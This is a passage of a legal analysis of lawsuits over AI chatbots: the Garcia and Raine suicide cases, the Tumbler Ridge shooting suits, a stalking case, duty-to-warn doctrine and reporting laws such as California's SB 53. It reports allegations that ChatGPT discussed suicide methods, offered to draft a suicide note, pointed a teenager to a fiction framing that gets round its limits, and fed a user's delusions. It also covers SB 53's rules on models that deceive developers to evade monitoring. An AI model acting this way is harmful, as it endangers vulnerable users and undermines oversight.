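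The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a choice made by AI, rather than by a person, is constitutionally protected expression.

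Under Florida law, a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk generally has a duty to reduce the risk or warn of it. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged such a duty, because the companies had released the app to the public and could control the danger. She also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia had alleged that Google knew about the dangers from its employees' research on similar chatbots, so an AI company's internal findings could become evidence in a case about another company's product.

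Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not decide whether the app was defective, whether the companies' warnings were inadequate or whether either had caused Sewell's death. She did not consider Section 230 because the companies had not relied on it in their motions. In January 2026, ten months before Garcia's case was due for trial, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other courts may treat the ruling as persuasive but don't have to follow it.

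### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, found months of conversations about suicide on his phone. That August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court. They make design and failure-to-warn claims under both strict liability and negligence.

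Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes told him to call a crisis line but also discussed methods of suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. In October 2025, they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam died.

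Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths, including Shamblin's. California has coordinated the ChatGPT injury cases in a proceeding called JCCP 5431, so one judge can manage the shared evidence and legal questions, as Kuhl does for social media. Each family still has to prove that ChatGPT harmed its own relative. Some plaintiffs live outside California. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued in the state's courts over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

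The Raines' warning claim covers the risks that a teenager might become dependent on ChatGPT, that it might give him harmful information, and that its safeguards might fail. The GPT-4o system card is useful evidence on dependence because it discussed emotional reliance before Adam began using ChatGPT. OpenAI's post about safeguards weakening in long conversations appeared four months after his death, so the Raines would need internal documents or expert evidence to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of that risk in time to warn him.

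The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned both Adam and his parents. An adequate warning might have told users that ChatGPT can become less safe during a long conversation and that they should not rely on it in a crisis. OpenAI could easily have shown this on Adam's screen, but he might have ignored it. His parents were more likely to act on it, but OpenAI had no direct way to contact them. It could have put a notice for parents in app stores or required a parent's email address when a teenager signed up. An alert about Adam's own messages would have been far more useful to his parents than a general notice about the product, but it would have required OpenAI to act on what it knew about one user and would have intruded on his privacy. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can send such alerts.

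OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms of use that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, prohibited self-harm content and forbade users to bypass safeguards. It also invoked Section 230. If confirmed, the 100 referrals will be significant evidence that the safeguards partly worked. But advice to call a crisis line is not a warning about ChatGPT, and a jury would want to know what else ChatGPT wrote in the same conversations.

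### The defenses

The legal authority on these defenses varies in strength. California has a statute on one of them, and appellate courts have ruled on similar arguments about books, songs and drugs. *K.G.M.* is a jury verdict about social media that still faces an appeal. *Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling, which assumed the alleged facts were true, and the Raines' account consists of allegations that OpenAI disputes.

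In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product for purposes of strict liability. The plaintiffs had relied on a mushroom guide and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court treated aeronautical charts as products because they are more like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. OpenAI would argue that software is not a product, comparing ChatGPT's words to the ideas in the book. The Raines would compare the system that produces those words to the compass.

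The judges in the social media cases disagreed on whether product liability applied to the platforms. Kuhl rejected strict product liability in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023) but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. A month later, Gonzalez Rogers decided feature by feature and allowed product claims over some defects, such as inadequate parental controls. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP sees the March 2026 verdicts as part of a wider willingness to apply product liability, including strict liability, to digital products and AI. The *K.G.M.* verdict supports only part of that reading, because the jury found negligence. The verdict also limits what a developer can gain by arguing that its chatbot is not a product, since a plaintiff who loses the strict liability claims can still argue that the company was careless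 and failed to warn.

In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs, which did not direct anyone to commit suicide at a particular time. A chatbot company can argue that holding it liable for dark conversations about death would also discourage valuable ones. But Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one person, sometimes after that person has said he intends to die.

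Kuhl rejected a First Amendment defense in *K.G.M.* because she found substantial evidence that the design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. That reasoning would cover a claim that ChatGPT's memory and constant availability made Adam dependent. It would help much less with a claim that what ChatGPT told him caused harm, because that harm would come from the content.

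A failure-to-warn claim raises a different free-speech issue, because it penalizes a company for not saying something. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. OpenAI could hardly dispute a warning that safeguards may weaken in long conversations, because it has published that information itself. It could more plausibly object to a label calling ChatGPT addictive.

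Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In the social media trials, the plaintiffs therefore had to separate the companies' features from users' posts, and Kuhl told the *K.G.M.* jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen. OpenAI has a weaker argument under Section 230 because no other user wrote ChatGPT's replies, and it does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the law's protection, but his remark is not binding.

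OpenAI could answer that a model learns from text other people wrote and responds to what the user types. That argument may be persuasive when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it is less so when the chatbot composes new advice. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an early appeal by Meta because Section 230 can provide a defense to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that loses a Section 230 argument before trial may therefore have to pay for discovery and a trial before it can appeal.

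Under California's model jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager discussing suicide with a chatbot does not meet that standard, because OpenAI was already testing how its models handled self-harm before Adam Raine used them.

It is harder to decide whether a company should have foreseen that a user would get around a safeguard. A user who spends hours devising a new way to defeat a filter may be doing something the company could not have anticipated. But Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT told him it could discuss suicide if the request was for fiction, a technique red-teamers have used for years. Even when misuse is foreseeable, a California jury can reduce the damages by assigning part of the fault to the user, though it may be reluctant to assign much to a suicidal 16-year-old.

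OpenAI's terms of service might help it prove that Adam broke its rules, but they are a poor substitute for a warning because they prohibit conduct instead of describing a danger, and few teenagers read them. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and it does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or willful wrongdoing. The rule against minors' use without parental consent could also hurt OpenAI, because it is evidence that the company recognized minors needed supervision. The Raines can ask what OpenAI did to check that a parent had agreed.

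California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system autonomously caused the harm. OpenAI could not, for example, escape liability by proving that no employee told ChatGPT to encourage suicide and that the model had developed the behavior in training. The statute expressly preserves other defenses, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so OpenAI could still argue that a reasonable developer would not have predicted the behavior.

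AB 316 does not create a duty to warn, and plaintiffs must still prove negligence or a defect. It took effect after Adam's death, and California courts presume that new laws are not retroactive. But they often apply new rules about how to conduct a trial to pending cases, so there are grounds to argue either way about whether AB 316 applies to the lawsuit over his death.

**Suicide as an intervening act.** Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's negligence and a death. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appellate decision, made an exception for a victim whose mental condition produced an uncontrollable impulse. It also held that a defendant who intentionally caused serious mental distress could be liable for a resulting suicide. That holding may be one reason the Raines now allege intentional misconduct.

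OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that a church's counselors had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide or refer him to a psychiatrist, because they were not treating him professionally and had little control over him. The case is an obstacle to any claim that ChatGPT merely failed to rescue Adam, but less of one to a claim that it made his condition worse, because the ordinary duty of care applies to a company that creates a danger. OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, but that case concerns harm to people other than the user.

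The defense that a warning would have changed nothing may be the hardest to overcome for a family whose main complaint is a missing warning. Victor Motus killed himself in 1998, days after he began taking the antidepressant Zoloft, and his widow sued Pfizer for not warning that the drug could increase the risk of suicide. Her claim that Pfizer had not adequately warned the prescribing doctor failed because he had not read the warnings Pfizer did provide. The federal trial court refused to presume that he would have heeded a better one, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment for Pfizer in 2004.

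The Raines would probably testify that they would have supervised Adam's use of ChatGPT or stopped it if they had known the risks. That testimony would be more direct than evidence of what Adam would have done. OpenAI could ask whether they had restricted his other apps after reading warnings, and whether he could have used ChatGPT without their knowledge. It could also cite Project MYST, a Meta study with the University of Chicago that came up at the *K.G.M.* trial. According to The American Bazaar, the study found that parental supervision, time limits and restricted access had little impact on children's social media use.

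The *K.G.M.* jury nevertheless decided that Meta's failure to warn was a substantial factor in her harm. The study also concerned routine supervision of social media, but parents who learn that their child is discussing suicide can do much more than set a time limit. They can stay with the child, call a doctor or remove dangerous objects from the house. An alert about the child's own messages would probably prompt them to act, even if a general notice about chatbots might not.

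## Whether an AI company must warn about a dangerous user, 1976–2026

An alert to Adam Raine's parents would have protected the user himself. The law is less likely to require a warning when a user threatens somebody else. Under the common law, a person generally has no duty to control another person's conduct or warn the people it endangers. For example, a diner who overhears a stranger planning to attack someone can legally say nothing.

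Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the likely victim. A hospital, for example, must take reasonable care to control a patient who may hurt others, and a doctor who carelessly fails to diagnose a patient's contagious disease can be liable to the people that patient infects.

### Tarasoff and its limits

The best-known use of this exception is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976). The court was deciding whether a lawsuit could proceed, so it assumed the plaintiffs' account was true. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist and two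 colleagues decided Poddar should be committed for observation, and asked the campus police for help. Officers detained him, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or under the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. The hospital's therapists had called the police, but they knew that Poddar was free again, so Tarasoff's parents could sue them for failing to warn her. The police had briefly held Poddar but had no special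 relationship with him, so the parents could not sue them.

The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Justice Mathew Tobriner replied that therapists need only show ordinary professional skill, and that the therapists in this case had allegedly predicted the killing. He called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

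Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a teenager who said he would kill a young child in his neighborhood. He killed one within a day, but he had not said which child he would kill, and the judges doubted that a general warning to local parents would have helped. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow them to disclose threats, and four recognize no duty of either kind.

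### Other ways to establish a duty

California's current test comes from Justice Kruger's opinion in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, and the U.S. Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. Under the test, a judge first asks whether a special relationship or some other circumstance created a duty to protect the plaintiff. If so, the judge considers whether policy reasons, such as the foreseeability of the harm and the burden on the defendant and the community, justify limiting that duty. These policy reasons cannot create a duty by themselves, so a shooting victim must show more than that an AI company could have foreseen the attack.

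The athletes could sue USA Taekwondo but not the Olympic Committee, according to Justia's *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*. The lower court had reasoned that USA Taekwondo registered coaches and could bar them from competitions. An AI company can similarly close a user's account, which helps plaintiffs somewhat. But closing an account doesn't stop an armed user from shooting someone, whereas a barred coach loses his access to athletes.

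A company may also take on a duty by starting to provide protection, as the Coast Guard did when it ran a lighthouse. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts extends this negligent-undertaking rule to third parties. A careless helper is liable for physical harm to a third person if the carelessness increased the risk of harm, if the harm resulted from reliance on the help, or if the helper had taken over a duty that someone else owed to that person.

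An AI company that reviews conversations for threats has arguably undertaken such a service. But this argument is difficult for plaintiffs, because a careless review usually leaves the victim no worse off than no review, and people who have never heard of the review cannot have relied on it. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that trained staff review conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. A later victim might try to prove that they relied on that announcement.

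A plaintiff doesn't need to prove a special relationship if the company helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who found a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station responsible because its broadcast had created the risk. Allegations that a chatbot helped plan an attack resemble *Weirum*, while allegations that a company banned a user and told nobody are much closer to *Tarasoff*.

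### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's safety system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account. Its staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it.

The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia, citing whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, alleges that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for notifying police.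 Lior describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). His letter does little to settle whether the company had a legal duty to alert them, because a person can regret not acting even when the law did not require it.

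Families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation. On September 21 the province filed its own suit. It seeks damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. By November there were 41 suits.

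OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the shooting happened and many of the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company said local courts were best suited to questions about the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun regulation. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

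Even if the cases stay in California, the judge may have to decide whether Canadian law governs some of the claims. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plan to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, despite legal privilege. The court required a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. A school's students might count as such a group. But the court did not settle whether a psychiatrist has a duty to warn.

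### OpenAI's defense and the sealed chats

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in October that *Tarasoff* should apply because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. On November 18 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. In response to Stacey, it argued that neither ChatGPT nor the defendants are licensed psychotherapists under California law.

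OpenAI is right that California's statute on therapists does not cover it, but this does not fully answer the families' argument, because the *Tarasoff* court relied on a broader rule about special relationships. *Brown* applied the same kind of rule to a sports organization. The families' harder task is to show that OpenAI's relationship with a user is close enough to justify a new duty. A therapist examines a patient, knows her history and can seek to have her committed, whereas OpenAI had the conversations from an account and could close the account. As far as the public record shows, Van Rootselaar had also not threatened a particular person in June 2025.

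OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This argument is more relevant to the claims about what ChatGPT told her than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns the company's decision after reading what she wrote.

In a December 7 motion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also says that her use fell by more than 90 percent after she complained about newer versions of the model. The refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they don't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. They could also help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals would have given the company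 many reasons to look at her account. How strong those reasons were depends on what she asked and when.

On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the conversations quoted in the court papers. The company had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. law that restricts when certain providers may disclose users' messages. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed redactions of weapons instructions and references to other people, and ordered the plaintiffs to file most of the papers publicly on December 8. The parties still had to negotiate over the complete chat logs. Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

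In the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the shooter's account.

### A victim who asked for help

A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe says she told OpenAI herself that her former boyfriend was dangerous. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Moghaddas, 2026), alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and generated dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and business contacts. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologized for an incorrect deactivation.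 He then sent the company frantic emails, one of which linked to a report that gave Doe's full name.

On November 13 Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified the man as her stalker and asked it to ban him. An employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks he threatened her, and in a text message on January 6, 2026, he asked, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him that month, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. Doe sued in April, the day after a court ordered his release on procedural grounds.

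| | *Tarasoff* | Tumbler Ridge | *Doe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the defendant learned of the danger | The patient told his psychologist | Automated flag and staff review | Automated flag, staff review, the user's emails and the victim's report |
| Likely victim | Identifiable, though unnamed | No particular victim publicly known | Named in the user's email and her own report |
| What the defendant did | Called the campus police | Banned the account | Banned the account, then restored it |
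| Harm | One death | Eight deaths | Stalking, threats and severe distress |

The table includes allegations that the plaintiffs have yet to prove. If Doe's allegations are true, her case avoids the problem of an unidentified victim. She also has a better negligent-undertaking argument than the Tumbler Ridge families, because OpenAI told her it was reviewing her report and she could argue that she relied on that. Her negligent-entrustment claim does not require a special relationship. Such a claim applies to anyone who supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know is likely to misuse it, such as someone lending a car to a drunk friend.

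Her case has other weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that her November message described harassment and increasingly unpredictable behavior, but no explicit threat to kill her. She also already knew that the man was stalking her, so a warning would have had to tell her something new, such as what he was planning. Doe did not have his chat logs when she sued, and she relies partly on a screenshot of conversation titles such as "Violence list expansion", which may not have been about her. Her injuries are also largely emotional, and negligence law gives less protection against emotional harm.

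### The arguments for and against a duty

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a narrow duty covering conversations that a company's automated systems have flagged as dangerous. Warning a victim would conflict less with a general-purpose chatbot company's role than with a therapist's, because the company has made a weaker promise of confidentiality. Judges could also ask an ordinary negligence question about how the company's staff responded, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

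The comparison with therapists may understate the harm to privacy. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or nobody, and some might stop if they thought the company could call the police. Many users who tell ChatGPT they are suicidal may have nobody else to talk to. Lior acknowledges that a broad duty to warn could encourage mass surveillance and give governments access to sensitive conversations. The duty could also lead companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn of threats, although Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness.

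Communications law is a smaller obstacle. Corley said OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, and the Act has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. But the exception allows disclosure without requiring it, and its wording covers disclosure to American government agencies. A company worried about the Act might have had to go through the FBI to reach the Canadian police.

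Even a prompt report may not prevent an attack. Campus police knew about Poddar and let him go. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have led someone to stop a shooting almost eight months later.

### Why an accurate detector raises so many false alarms

The *Tarasoff* court was willing to accept some unnecessary warnings, but each therapist sees only a limited number of patients. An AI company monitors far more people, almost none of whom will kill anyone. The following numbers are invented:

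- A chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 will try to kill someone in the next year.
- An automated detector flags 95 percent of those 500 people.
- It wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

The detector produces:

500 × 0.95 = 475 correct flags

499,999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 500,000 false alarms

Only about one flagged user in 1,050 is dangerous, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless users. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would have to find 475 dangerous people among half a million, nearly all of them harmless users such as novelists, gamers and angry teenagers.

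Human review would help a great deal. If reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the correct flags, the police would receive about 5,400 reports, of which 428, or about one in 13, would concern dangerous people. The company would still have missed 72 of the 500 dangerous users. Some people would think it well worth investigating 12 harmless users to find one potential killer, but a police visit can itself be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

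The same detector would do much better with therapy patients who have already threatened a particular person, solely because dangerous people are more common among them. If 50 out of 1,000 such patients would go on to attack, it would correctly flag about 48 of them and raise only one false alarm.

This is a strong objection to requiring a report for every automated flag, but a weaker one when trained reviewers have read the conversations and concluded that a threat is credible. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that this happened. A duty limited to such cases would produce far fewer reports, though reviewers who feared liability might start calling more threats credible.

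### Company policies and legislation

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had broadened its criteria for referring users to the police. The federal rule on later safety measures generally barred the families from using that change to prove negligence.

Legislatures have so far paid more attention to users who may harm themselves than to those who may harm others. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. It does not require operators to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else.

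Federal law on child sexual abuse material offers one possible model. Online providers must report apparent material when they actually know of it, but they don't have to search for it. A similar law on violent threats would spare companies from having to monitor everyone and give them a clearer rule than a jury's later view of what was reasonable. It would be harder to write, because reviewers can usually recognize an illegal image by looking at it, while a description of a school shooting might be a plan, a nightmare or part of a novel.

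## Statutes that require companies to report the dangers they find, 1972–2026

The federal law on child abuse images is one of many statutes that require companies to tell the government about dangers they find. A failure-to-warn suit usually begins after someone is hurt, but a company can violate a reporting statute even if nobody is injured.

### Reporting laws for products and chemicals

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers household goods such as toys, heaters and furniture. Section 15(b) requires companies that make, import, distribute or sell these products to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They cannot wait until they are certain. The Commission interprets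 "immediately" as within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure whether it must report can normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

Fines can reach $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series. Deliberate violations can also be crimes. In 2023 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted two executives who had failed to report that their companies' Gree dehumidifiers could catch fire. The case was the first prosecution of individual executives for this offense, and in 2025 a judge sentenced each man to more than three years in prison.

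The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 has a similar rule for chemicals. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must immediately inform the EPA. The agency's guidance allows 30 days, or 24 hours for emergencies such as a spill.

The best-known case under section 8(e) concerned PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of a pregnant worker and, later, of her baby. The EPA alleged in 2004 that the company had failed to report both this result and the presence of PFOA in drinking water near its West Virginia plant. The agency had received the blood data from a lawyer suing DuPont. In December 2005 the company agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.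 The EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental statute.

A blood test like DuPont's doesn't prove that the chemical injured the baby, which would have been a serious weakness in an injury suit. Section 8(e) required only that the result indicate a substantial risk. But the penalty came 24 years after the test, and DuPont earned about $2 billion in 2005. A company that expects its findings to stay secret might risk such a penalty.

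Neither statute covers an ordinary chatbot, because one applies to chemicals and the other to physical articles. However, a talking toy that contains a language model is a consumer product like any other toy.

### Could California prosecute an AI manager for silence?

California's Penal Code section 387, which FindLaw reproduces, makes companies and managers criminally liable for failing to report a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Prosecutions Under Penal Code 387* gives the law's nickname as "Be a Manager, Go to Jail". A company or manager who actually knows of such a danger has 15 days to notify Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, and to warn affected employees, both in writing. They must do so immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager who knowingly fails to do so can go to prison for up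 to three years, and a corporation can be fined up to $1 million.

Much of the wording would suit a case against an AI developer. "Product" includes intangible goods and services, so a prosecutor would not have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. "Manager" includes a person with management authority and significant responsibility for research or testing, which probably describes the head of a safety team. The definition of actual knowledge is also broader than usual, since the manager needs only to have information that would convince a reasonable person in that position that the danger exists.

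Two other parts of the definition are much harder to satisfy. The foreseeable use of the product must create a "substantial probability" of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure to a hazardous substance. A fault that seriously injures one user in a million could justify a warning under tort law, but that probability is hard to call substantial. The danger must also be one that at least one of 12 listed agencies has authority to regulate. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports about AI incidents, is not on the list.

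Section 387's list of agencies includes the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Food and Drug Administration and Cal/OSHA, so the section could plausibly apply to a manager who hid a danger in an AI toy, a medical device or a warehouse robot. It probably does not apply to the manager of a general-purpose chatbot.

Even where the statute applies, it does not require a warning to customers. Under Cal/OSHA's *Corporate Criminal Liability Act* (1991), a procedure for its own staff, the agency telephones the responsible regulator within 24 hours. The company generally doesn't have to report a hazard if it removes it before the deadline. A developer that withdrew a dangerous update within a few days, as OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic one, might therefore not have to report it. Prosecutors cannot use a notification against any manager in a criminal case, except in a case of perjury or false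 statements, which makes reporting safer for managers.

### What SB 53 requires

In September 2025, California passed a reporting law specifically for AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving the government ways to check it.

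SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for fine-tuning. Many of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators changed both to reduce opposition.

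Most of SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encourages self-harm does not meet this definition, even if it harms many people in separate incidents, so a developer could discover that fault in testing and have nothing to report under the law.

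A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer chooses most of the content but must comply with it. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

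Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies need only provide basic details such as intended uses, while large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report, so SB 53 has turned part of a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. A plaintiff could request that text in discovery.

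Some risks arise before release, when only employees are using a model. Large developers must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. The law doesn't specify how thorough the assessments must be.

The strictest deadlines are for a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

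- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

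A frontier developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymized totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

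SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless statement can therefore violate it, whereas common-law fraud generally requires more than carelessness. The attorney general would not have to show that anybody relied on the statement.

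SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee proves that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as firing, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what they have done about each report.

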